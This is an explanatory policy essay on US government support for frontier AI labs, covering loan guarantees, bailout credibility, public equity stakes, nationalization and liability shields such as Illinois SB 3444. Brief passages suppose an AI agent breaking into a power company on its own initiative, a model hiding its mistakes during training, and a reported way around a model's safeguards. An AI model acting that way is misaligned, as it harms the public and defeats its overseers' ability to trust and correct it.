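In a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed extending the chip-factory tax credit to AI servers and AI data centers, partly to "de-risk early investment" (Lehane, 2025). In the same letter, OpenAI asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of things the industry needs, such as copper, transformers and chip materials, but did not ask for a guarantee on its own data centers. But the tax credit, at 35% of the whole cost, would be worth $3.5 billion to the owner of the invented data center, about twice the average cost of the guarantee.

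Friar, the finance chief, went further at a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her saying that a backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more for a project. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop, she answered, "Exactly." A guarantee can have both effects, as in the invented example, where it cut the interest rate from 25%, which the owner could not pay, to 4% and let the owner borrow the entire cost.

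Her reason for wanting a guarantee was less persuasive. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she pointed to the uncertain lifespan of AI data centers. Lenders are right to worry about this, but a guarantee would move the risk to taxpayers without reducing it.

Friar retracted the suggestion that evening. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, adding that the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

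In a November 6 post, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," and said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. This is consistent with the October letter only because the letter asked for a tax credit rather than a guarantee.

A podcast released the same week made the denial harder to believe. Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume* quotes Altman calling the government "the insurer of last resort" for anything that grows big enough, and citing past financial crises. Altman said in his post that the question had been about insuring catastrophes, as the government does for nuclear power, and not about bailing out a company. That seems plausible, although he mentioned financial crises himself.

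Sacks, then the White House AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout on the same day as Altman's post. His reason was that the country has at least five major frontier model companies and others would replace any that failed (ProgramBusiness, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout*, 2025).

On November 18, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, asking whether anyone had planned an "explicit or implicit backstop" for OpenAI or another AI firm. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to step in, and accused it of seeking guarantees that could prop up its commercial data centers. OpenAI's October letter gives that accusation little support,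 since it requested the guarantees for suppliers, but the accusation fits what Friar said.

Warren then wrote to Altman on January 29, 2026. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), a release from her office, says that the White House never answered her first letter. In her letter to Altman, she noted that OpenAI had committed to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. She asked how the company would pay and when it would seek a bailout, and requested a reply by February 13.

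Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools," but objected to taxpayers taking the risk while executives and investors take the profit. Her objection applies well to the first row of the table, where the owner gains $1.28 billion without investing any money, but less well to a guarantee with a high fee.

### Guarantees for chip factories

Altman's post allowed one exception. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States, he wrote, and this was "different from governments guaranteeing private-benefit datacenter buildouts," according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*

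The case for a loan guarantee is stronger for a chip factory than for a data center. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war or blockade there would hurt American carmakers, hospitals and armed forces as well as AI labs. A factory in Arizona gives all of them some protection, but its owner cannot easily charge them for it. That kind of benefit could justify a guarantee. A data center's owner can sell nearly everything the center produces, so it gives others fewer benefits they don't pay for. The owner's lenders are also worse off if the business fails, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

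But the two kinds of guarantee are more closely linked than Altman's wording suggests. Cheaper factories could lower the price OpenAI pays for chips. And if demand for AI collapsed, a factory built mainly to supply data centers would fail at about the same time as its customers, so a government that had guaranteed only factories could still lose a lot of money on AI.

### Federal credit since the refusal

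Sacks refused, but said the administration wanted to make "permitting and power generation easier." Federal lending since then has gone largely to power companies.

The $1 billion loan for Three Mile Island closed less than two weeks after his post. The borrower is Constellation, which has agreed to sell the plant's power to Microsoft. Power Magazine describes the loan as a guarantee. In February 2026 the government lent $26.5 billion to two utilities owned by Southern Company, in Georgia and Alabama, for gas plants, nuclear upgrades, batteries and power lines. In June it announced $17.5 billion in loans to speed up ten large nuclear reactors. ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) connects these loans to the power demand of data centers. The government then made a loan of up to $3.26 billion to AEP Texas. In *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas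 grid*, Patteson (2026) expects the money to fund roughly 100 transmission projects.

None of these borrowers is a frontier developer. The utilities benefit most directly, and the labs benefit indirectly because they need the electricity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) estimates that Southern will save over $300 million a year in interest, about 1.1% of the loan, and that customers will eventually save over $7 billion. If the data centers never arrive, a utility may have built too much capacity and would still have to repay the loan. It would probably try to recover the cost from its other customers first, and taxpayers would lose only if it defaulted. Under an administration pledge, technology companies are to pay for the new power and grid upgrades they need, which would protect those customers if the companies keep to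 it.

The energy loan office has a fairly good record. The Department of Energy's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation* puts actual and estimated losses at $1.03 billion by June 30, 2026, or 2.0% of the $52.8 billion paid out since 2005. It also reports a net gain to the budget of $5.87 billion, but that figure is misleading because it includes the interest the office received and leaves out the interest the Treasury paid to borrow the money. The loss rate is more useful, but borrowers have repaid only $17.8 billion, which leaves much of the lending still at risk.

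Data centers would not necessarily have the same loss rate, either. In 2025, Congress appropriated $1 billion for credit subsidies and administration in the office's main program, which is less than the average loss on the hypothetical data center.

Companies that rely on state backing also take a political risk. After the change of administration, the office said it was withdrawing $29.9 billion of loans and conditional commitments it had inherited, according to Latitude Media (2026). These included a guarantee of nearly $5 billion for a power line from Kansas. Courts are still deciding whether the cancellations were legal.

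### Is a refusal in advance believable?

The invented data center can also show how much a refusal has to achieve. Suppose the government promises nothing, but lenders think there is a probability *r* that it would repay them in full after a flop. The most they can charge is $12 billion, since the center never earns more. They will lend at that price if

0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × [12*r* + 2(1 − *r*)] ≥ 10.4

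which holds when *r* is at least 0.2. So a one-in-five chance of a rescue is enough to get this wasteful data center built. The government has signed nothing and the budget shows nothing. To stop it, officials would have to convince lenders that the chance of a rescue was below 20%.

A government may be able to keep a promise not to rescue lenders when only one is exposed. If a single data center fails and its lender loses $8.4 billion, the government can refuse a rescue without much harm to anyone else. But suppose twenty such centers fail in the same month because demand for AI was lower than everyone expected. The lenders together lose $168 billion, some stop lending to ordinary businesses, and officials estimate that a recession would cost the country $500 billion. Even a government that meant its promise would then have a strong reason to break it. Lenders can foresee this, so each has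 more reason to expect a rescue if the others are lending too.

Sacks's argument applies better to the failure of one lab than to a failure across the industry. If one of five labs fails because its models are bad, the other four can serve its customers, but they can't if all five have overestimated demand. His argument is also about labs, whereas in 2008 the government was mostly worried about lenders.

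The government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt on September 15, 2008, and the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG the next day. Congress later barred the Federal Reserve from emergency lending to save a single failing company, but the Federal Reserve can still lend through a program open to many firms. This makes it more believable that it would refuse to rescue one troubled lender, and gives lenders another reason to prefer getting into trouble at the same time as others.

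It is also unclear who still stands behind the promise not to rescue AI companies. By June 2026 Sacks was no longer AI czar, as *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) notes, and Trump was hinting that he favored federal stakes in AI companies. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in late October, during a fall in technology shares, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom. If Bessent is right, the government can easily keep the promise. Otherwise it may have to improvise, and a government with no plan for letting firms fail is more likely to rescue them.

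Some Democrats want a firmer commitment against bailouts. A House resolution from Casar (2026) opposes any rescue of insolvent AI firms, or of financial firms exposed to them, including through emergency Federal Reserve lending, a Treasury fund that backed money market funds in 2008, direct capital injections, or debt guarantees. It calls for failed AI firms to go through ordinary bankruptcy. The resolution is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*), so all of these tools would remain available even if the House passed it.

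The bankruptcy proposal is probably the most useful part. When a data center's owner goes bankrupt, a new owner can buy it cheaply and keep it running. Anthropic's experience with FTX showed that an investor's collapse need not disrupt a lab. Officials can more easily allow a failure if they expect it to be orderly.

Limiting how many lenders are exposed would help too, but policy may be moving the other way. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) criticize the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets, for effectively exempting some data center debt from important rules in the summer of 2026. They argue that this makes it easier to package risky debt and sell it throughout the financial system. They also criticize a bill that would help companies build data centers faster, which the Senate passed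 in November and is now before the House. Following the law professor Cheryl Block, they call such measures "covert" bailouts, which help firms through looser rules or lower taxes instead of cash.

"Bailout" seems too strong a word for a faster permit, which saves a company time but doesn't cover its losses. The bond rules are more worrying because, although they cost taxpayers nothing today, the government will find it harder to refuse a bailout later if the rules spread AI debt among many more lenders.

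A government could instead promise only that shareholders will lose everything, even if it rescues others. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, regulators protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, but not its shareholders. This narrower promise is easier to believe because keeping it does less damage. But it would not have stopped the hypothetical data center. The owner put in no money and had nothing to lose, so only lenders who were afraid to lend could have stopped the project.

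## Public ownership, from minority stakes to nationalization

A government that takes on part of a company's risk can ask for shares in return. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has announced deals for shares in more than two dozen companies since 2025. In June 2026 the president said he might do the same with AI labs. Others want the government to own half of each lab, or to nationalize the labs, which means taking full ownership of them.

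### What a stake brings

Public ownership can give the government a share of a company's profits and a say in its decisions, and it can give the company new money. Any of these can come without the others.

Suppose the bakery is worth $100,000 and the town wants 5% of it. The town could pay the bakery $5,263 for newly issued shares. It would then own 5% of a business worth $105,263, the bakery could buy an oven, and nobody would have lost anything. If the town instead bought shares from the baker's brother, the money would go to him rather than to the bakery. And if the baker and her brother gave the town 5% of their shares, they would be $5,000 poorer and the town $5,000 richer, but the bakery would have as much cash and debt as before. A donated stake works like a tax on the owners, perhaps a good one, that raises no money for the company.

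A government can also gain some control over a company without a claim on its profits. To get approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel gave the U.S. government a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions.

The main precedent for a government stake in a technology company is Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the struggling chipmaker in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded but not yet paid. Intel got the cash sooner and with fewer conditions, but its shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for money they had expected to get free. The stake is passive, with no seat on the board. By July 2026 it was worth five times what the government had paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker, a paper gain of roughly $35 billion.

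That supports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's argument that taxpayers do better when the government gets shares in return for its grants. But one big winner out of two dozen deals is weak evidence, and the government could insist on shares only because Intel needed the money. The same was true of nine quantum computing companies that agreed in May 2026 to give up shares for about $2 billion in grants (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The leading AI labs are not in that position, at least not yet.

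| Case | Share of profits | Say in decisions | New money from government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | About 10% | Very little | $8.9bn, formerly grants |
| U.S. Steel | None | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions | None |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | Not reported | None |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes and board seats | None |

### OpenAI's offer

Sam Altman has reportedly been suggesting some kind of public stake to the administration since early 2025. President Trump confirmed the discussions on June 5, 2026, telling reporters about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public." He added that people would be surprised how close he was to Senator Bernie Sanders on the economics.

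The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of itself, a stake worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation that spring. Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan might need an act of Congress. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund modeled loosely on Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Anthropic, Google and Meta would give up similar stakes.

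OpenAI's 5% comes to about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would get about $6. Even that would be hard to pay, because fast-growing companies tend to spend their profits instead of distributing them. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time." Until then, the fund could raise cash only by selling its shares.

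The cabinet disagreed about where the shares should go. Lutnick wanted something like a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares in Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

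Most of the industry was unenthusiastic. Semafor reported a cold response from executives at Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic had mentioned sovereign wealth funds in a policy paper, but a source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that the company had not discussed a stake with the administration. Anthropic declined to comment. No lab has since announced a deal, and a deal may be harder to make now that Anthropic has public shareholders. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 5% gift would cost them $75 billion, and some would surely go to court over whether the directors had the authority to make it.

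The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* suggests that OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake looks like a hedge against Sanders's proposed 50%. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) raises the possibility that the labs want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

The insurance could be worth a lot to OpenAI because a donated stake, though it raises no money itself, could lower the company's borrowing costs. Suppose OpenAI borrows $1 trillion over the next few years, and lenders charge it one percentage point less because they think the government is more likely to rescue a company it partly owns. OpenAI would save $10 billion a year and recover the $42.6 billion cost of its gift in a little over four years. Taxpayers would have received the shares, but they would also have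 given an implicit guarantee without anyone deciding to give it.

### Senator Sanders's half

Sanders introduced a much larger version on June 18. The summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares, on every company with at least $200 million of AI sales a year. The first payments would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and smaller companies would pay when they reached the threshold. Companies such as Google would have to split off their AI businesses, also within 90 days, so that the public would own half of each AI business and none of the rest of the company.

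A fund run by seven commissioners would hold the shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's votes to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an op-ed from his Senate office, Senator Bernie Sanders adds that the government would get as many board seats as everyone else combined. With half the votes, the government could block almost any decision but could not pass one alone.

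Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right (it comes to about $1,030), but if the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell $350 billion of shares a year, more than four times what investors paid in Anthropic's record offering. It would also lose votes as it sold, with its holding falling from 50% to 47.5% after a year and to about 30% after ten. The commissioners could avoid this by pressing the companies to pay dividends, but then they would have less to spend on everything else, including safety.

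When asked what would happen if the labs never made a profit, Sanders replied that Americans could not lose: "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (quoted in Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*). That is true when the fund receives the shares. But a few years later, 340 million people might be relying on a check whose size depended on AI share prices, and any government would find it painful to let those prices collapse. The bill would forbid using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with other money.

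The tax could also reduce private investment. Suppose a new lab needs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of being worth $15 billion to its investors, and otherwise fails. On average, they get back $1.5 billion, so they invest. If the government would take half of that $15 billion, they get back $0.75 billion on average and do not invest. A tax that fell only on today's largest AI companies would not have this effect, provided investors believed Congress would never repeat it.

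Putting government directors on every board could also reduce competition. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, points out that antitrust law forbids one person from serving as a director of two competitors, because the companies might then stop competing. The bill would prohibit the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the government's directors have the same goals.

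Some coordination would be good for safety. A fund that owned half of both Alder and Birch would, like any investor with shares in both, have little reason to object if Alder delayed its flawed model. Unlike most investors, it could also press Birch to wait. But the same directors could also keep prices up at both companies, which would raise the public's software bills along with its dividend.

Altman met Sanders in June and told him he supported public equity in AI companies, but not a 50% stake. Munis thinks the bill is unlikely to become law. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists Sanders as the only sponsor and shows no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it.

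### Taking over labs that fail

In an August 2026 article, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take full ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the financial markets reject them. Their argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

Schneier and Sanders begin by doubting that the labs can ever make a lasting profit, because frontier models are expensive to train and soon out of date, the best ones perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. OpenAI's trouble in raising money supports their doubt, though Anthropic's growth and record share sale are evidence against it. Neither company's record settles the question, since both have promised to spend far more money than they have.

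Schneier and Sanders argue that the labs would collapse if investors gave up, and that a great many people would miss the products. But a trained model would still exist after a bankruptcy. Running it costs little compared with creating it, so a buyer could acquire it cheaply and keep serving the customers. The training of the next model might end, so a public agency would have to justify its cost by the models it went on to build.

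Two of Schneier and Sanders's claims conflict here. Suppose the next model costs $10 billion to train and is worth $2 billion a month to its users, after the cost of running it. If a free model of the same quality arrives four months later, the public gains only $8 billion from having had the first one early. That is less than the training cost, so the agency should not have built it. A public lab therefore adds less by staying ahead when free models follow more closely. Schneier and Sanders could answer that the free models are close behind partly because their developers learn from the leaders, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in 2025. If the leaders stopped, the followers would slow down too, and a public lab could be worth many times its cost. Their case depends on this argument, which they don't make.

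They suggest that the government could manage the labs' research as it does the national laboratories, and their computing like a water or power utility. They note that Congress already oversees $200 billion a year in research spending. Anthropic's operating expenses, at their latest quarterly rate, would be $70 billion a year, and OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. Funding both would take about half of that budget, though revenue from customers would presumably cover much of the expense.

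The cost also depends on when the government takes over. Schneier and Sanders want it to catch the companies "as they fall," without a golden parachute for executives or investors. If the government takes over a company before bankruptcy, it also takes on the company's contracts. Anthropic's include hundreds of billions of dollars of computing that the company cannot cancel. After bankruptcy, the government could buy the models and hire the staff, while suppliers took their losses. That would be cheaper for taxpayers, but some staff would have left by then.

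More researchers would leave over pay. Schneier and Sanders would put them on civil-service terms, which rarely go far above $200,000 a year, and let anyone who dislikes this go elsewhere. The national laboratories pay more. Private contractors or universities run nearly all of them, so their employees are not civil servants. An AI agency could copy this arrangement, but it still could not match the shares that private labs give their researchers.

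Their final premise is that democratic oversight would produce models that are open, free of advertising, and aligned with democratic values. Whether it would depends heavily on who is in office. In the year they wrote, an elected administration was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions on domestic surveillance. Congress could write such restrictions into a public lab's founding law, but it could also impose them on private labs and has not done so.

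### A public lab at work

Schneier and Sanders mention public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. The Swiss effort shows what a public lab can do at modest cost. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center built a model called Apertus and released it in September 2025. Anyone can download the model, its code and the instructions for assembling its training data. The developers trained it on more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and left out material from websites that had asked AI companies not to use it.

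The program behind Apertus had a budget of a little over 20 million Swiss francs, or about $25 million, and 10 million processor-hours on a public supercomputer. Renting that computing commercially, at $2 to $3 per processor-hour, would cost another $20–30 million. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $190 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it spent the equivalent of the whole Swiss budget, computing included, about every six hours.

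Apertus is about what one would expect for the money. On tests of general knowledge, the larger version was roughly level with Llama 3.1, a model of similar size that Meta had released fourteen months earlier, and it was weaker at mathematics and programming. It has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this one took

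6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

operations, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

Public institutions can build a useful model and be far more open about it than any frontier developer. Whether they could lead the field is untested, because no public lab has had the money to try. Singapore's program trained its first models from scratch but has built later ones on models that private companies released for free. That was sensible for a small country, but it would not work for a developer that is meant to lead.

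### The case against public ownership

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all these plans, from full nationalization down to a 5% gift. It expects public ownership to slow innovation, reward companies with political connections, and give politicians control over information.

R Street argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so innovation needs many firms to try and most to fail. If the government owns part of the existing firms, it argues, officials will protect them. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly where and at what price. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board under President Carter, found it so devoted to the airlines it regulated that he helped to abolish it.

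That is a good argument against letting officials decide who may compete, but the board did not own any airlines. A government could own 5% of every large lab without deciding who may start a new one, or it could own nothing and license every lab.

Favoritism is a more direct consequence of owning shares. If the government held 5% of OpenAI and nothing in Anthropic, a Pentagon contract that raised OpenAI's value by $100 billion would bring the public fund $5 billion, while the same contract for Anthropic would bring it nothing. The 21% corporate tax already gives the government a financial interest in every profitable company, but no reason to prefer one to another. Equal stakes in all the big labs, as OpenAI reportedly proposed, would come closer to that neutrality but would still leave newcomers at a disadvantage.

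Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government that owns part of an AI company can't be neutral in any of its other roles either. The government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, he notes in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. As a part-owner, it would also have an interest in how much they owe when they harm someone.

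David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, worries most about political control. R Street quotes his warning that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward," and his fear of a "Central Government AI" with power over information and human behavior. If people increasingly get their news and advice from a few models, whoever controls them can influence what people believe.

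R Street supports this with two cases. In one, Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and their late-night jokes about the president. The government owns no part of those broadcasters, so if anything, the case suggests that politicians can interfere with speech without owning shares.

The U.S. Steel case is more telling because the administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with the same power over a lab could object to the closure of a data center in a swing state, or to a chatbot's answer about the president. Interference with a chatbot could be harder to detect than a decision to keep a plant open, because people outside the company might not notice that the chatbot had become slightly more polite about one party.

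I think this is a strong objection to giving officials votes or vetoes over particular models, but a weak one to a small non-voting stake.

 Someone who accepts it could still want the public to have the shares.

### Control without ownership

The Carr case is part of a broader pattern of soft nationalization, in which the state gains increasing control over a company that stays privately owned. The government might begin by making labs report what they are training, then set security rules, restrict who can buy the models, claim first use of computing power in an emergency, and put its own people inside the company. On this view, it will keep adding such powers until its security concerns are met, and will take over a lab only if those powers are not enough.

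There are practical reasons to expect this. Google and Meta have built AI into businesses worth trillions of dollars, and it would be hard to separate from them. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and buying Anthropic and OpenAI at their recent valuations would cost about $2.75 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

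These obstacles would matter less in an emergency. A government that thought a lab was about to build something that could decide a war might find the money, or launch a Manhattan Project for AI. But it would probably need authorization from Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them within two months because no law had authorized the seizure.

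The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. It predicts that the government will first seek information about the labs, then a say over what they release, and then the use of their models in its own secret work. China's government has less need to seize its labs, because it can already steer them in other ways.

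The events of 2026 do not neatly follow the order from minority stakes to nationalization. Anthropic's models were already running on classified systems when its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons began. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful use. According to the Cairo Review, the underlying disagreement was over who sets the limits on use.

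The government then used its power as a customer, but Anthropic kept its limits despite losing federal business and receiving the supply-chain label. The government also continued to rely on the company. By June, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had engineers working inside the agency.

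The government had more success in stopping a release. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, after officials heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly warned about it. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. The department lifted the controls within weeks, but it had restricted access to one of the world's best models without owning any shares in Anthropic.

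A milder executive order the same month invited labs to let the government test new models for 30 days before release, and did not create a licensing system. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe that officials expect early access whether or not the order requires it. The companies have little evidence of what would happen if they refused.

### What ownership would add

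If the government can already interrupt a release, it may have little to gain from owning the lab. It can also raise money through taxes, but shares have the advantage of being valuable before a company makes a profit. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion in November while roughly breaking even, so a tax on its profits would have raised almost nothing, but half its shares would have been worth about $750 billion.

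Ownership adds most to the government's power when it wants a company to do something. Officials can forbid a release or refuse to buy a model without owning the company, but the Pentagon could not make Anthropic remove its limits, while an owner could have ordered it to. An owner also has what economists call residual control, the power to decide questions that no law or contract covers. If a lab finds during training that its new model has started hiding its mistakes, and no rule covers this, a regulator may need months to write one, while an owner can halt the training the same day.

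A government that owned a lab could also tell it to carry on. A private company can refuse the government, and the government can restrict the company, so each limits what the other can do with a powerful model. Under full government ownership, only Congress, the courts and the employees would be left to object. The employees might be the most effective, since the government can't make researchers stay after it buys their lab.

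A small stake provides hardly any of this control. With half the votes, the government could stop a training run but not start one. A law could provide the same veto more cheaply and cover every lab at once, including those too small for Sanders's tax. Board seats would give the government better information. A government director might have heard about the problem with Fable before Amazon did, although an inspector based at Anthropic might have too.

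## What counts as a liability shield

A liability shield is any rule that reduces what a developer would otherwise owe for harm it causes. A government can use one to help a lab without giving it money or taking shares. Politicians also use the term "liability shield" for measures that leave every victim's claim intact.

The word "otherwise" makes the definition depend on what the law already gives victims, which is uncertain for AI. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls it unsettled whether AI companies have a legal responsibility to secure their models against contributing to harm (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). Ryan Calo, a law professor, expects that courts will mostly decline to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).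 If Calo is right, a rule that protected developers only from strict liability would take little away from victims today, while a rule against negligence suits would remove the claim they are most likely to win.

### Five kinds of shield

Suppose the baker's driver glances at his phone and hits the cyclist. A court would ordinarily make the bakery pay her $300,000. The driver was negligent but not reckless. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, such as racing another van past a school.

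Under full immunity, the cyclist has no claim, no matter how badly the bakery behaved. Legislatures rarely grant this, though Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, comes fairly close.

A higher fault standard makes the victim prove something worse than carelessness, such as recklessness or intent. Many American states use this standard to protect bystanders who give first aid, because legislators would rather have clumsy help than no help.

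A safe harbor protects a defendant from liability if they have met stated conditions. For instance, a state might protect bakeries that fit speed limiters to their vans, or bakeries that post a road safety policy on their websites. Both rules are safe harbors, but only the first is likely to prevent injuries.

A liability cap limits how much a plaintiff can recover but doesn't change the claim itself. The cyclist still has to prove only negligence, but she can't collect more than the cap.

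Most American tort law comes from the states, so a broad enough preemption statute could remove nearly every claim the cyclist has. Unless Congress creates a federal claim to replace the ones it removes, preemption has the same effect as immunity.

| Rule | What the bakery owes | What would make it pay in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | $300,000 | |
| Full immunity | $0 | Nothing |
| Recklessness standard | $0 | Proof that the driver was reckless |
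| Safe harbor for vans with speed limiters | $0 | A van without one |
| Cap of $100,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Preemption of state claims | $0 | A federal claim for the same injury |

Real bills often combine several of these. Under an indemnity, by contrast, the cyclist keeps her whole claim and gets her money, but from someone else who has promised to pay the bakery's damages.

### Antitrust waivers and lenient regulators

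Two other measures sound like liability shields but do not affect the cyclist's claim at all.

Suppose the town's two bakeries agree to stop one-hour deliveries until they have both fitted speed limiters to their vans. Cyclists would be safer, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a service, and customers or the government might sue. An antitrust waiver would protect the bakeries from those suits, but a cyclist hit by one of their vans could still sue for her injuries. Dario Amodei has asked for this kind of antitrust relief so that AI labs could coordinate on safety.

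A regulator can also promise leniency. The town's road inspector might decide not to fine bakeries that report their own accidents, hoping to learn which junctions are dangerous. American aviation has had a similar program since the 1970s that spares pilots some penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional violations. Fines go to the government, so waiving them takes no compensation away from the injured person.

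### Reading the Illinois bill

The most explicit proposal to shield frontier developers was the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill better known as SB 3444. It combined a safe harbor with a higher fault standard. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had published certain safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

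The bill covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. The first figure is about sixteen times what the Swiss developers used for Apertus. Meeting either threshold was enough, so a lab that found a way to train with fewer operations could still qualify by spending enough. The bill did not protect a hospital or bank that merely used the model. Victims could still have sued such a customer for negligence, and a customer that lost might have had trouble recovering the cost from the developer.

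A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Some invented cases show where these lines fall:

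- A terrorist follows a model's instructions to make a nerve agent, and 150 people die. This is a critical harm.
- An AI agent breaks into a power company on its own initiative and causes $2 billion of damage. This is also a critical harm.
- A criminal directs a model, step by step, through the same attack on the power company. This is not a critical harm, because a human was in charge and there was no weapon of the listed kinds.
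- A chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself. This is nowhere near the threshold, and his parents' claim would be unaffected.

Oddly, the threshold removes a developer's liability for negligence once the harm is large enough. Someone hurt in a nerve-agent attack could sue the developer for negligence if the attack killed or seriously injured 98 other people, but not if the number was 99. A developer whose agent caused $990 million of property damage through carelessness could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion.

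This makes commercial sense. A lab can usually survive a $100 million judgment, while Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the largest harms. But victims of those harms are also the least likely to find anyone else who can pay. A cap on liability would have protected the labs from ruin and still left victims some compensation, whereas SB 3444 left them none.

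### The price of protection in Illinois

To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol before releasing the model. The protocol had to summarize, at a high level, how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks, and whether it uses outside evaluators. It also had to cover how the developer secures the model against theft, how it would monitor for and respond to problems, and how it decides that a model needs further assessment. At release, the developer had to publish a report naming the model and summarizing its test results and how it responded to them.

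The bill set no quality standard for any of this. A developer could satisfy the clause on outside evaluators by writing that it uses none. It could also redact trade secrets and proprietary information, and the bill appointed nobody to check the redactions.

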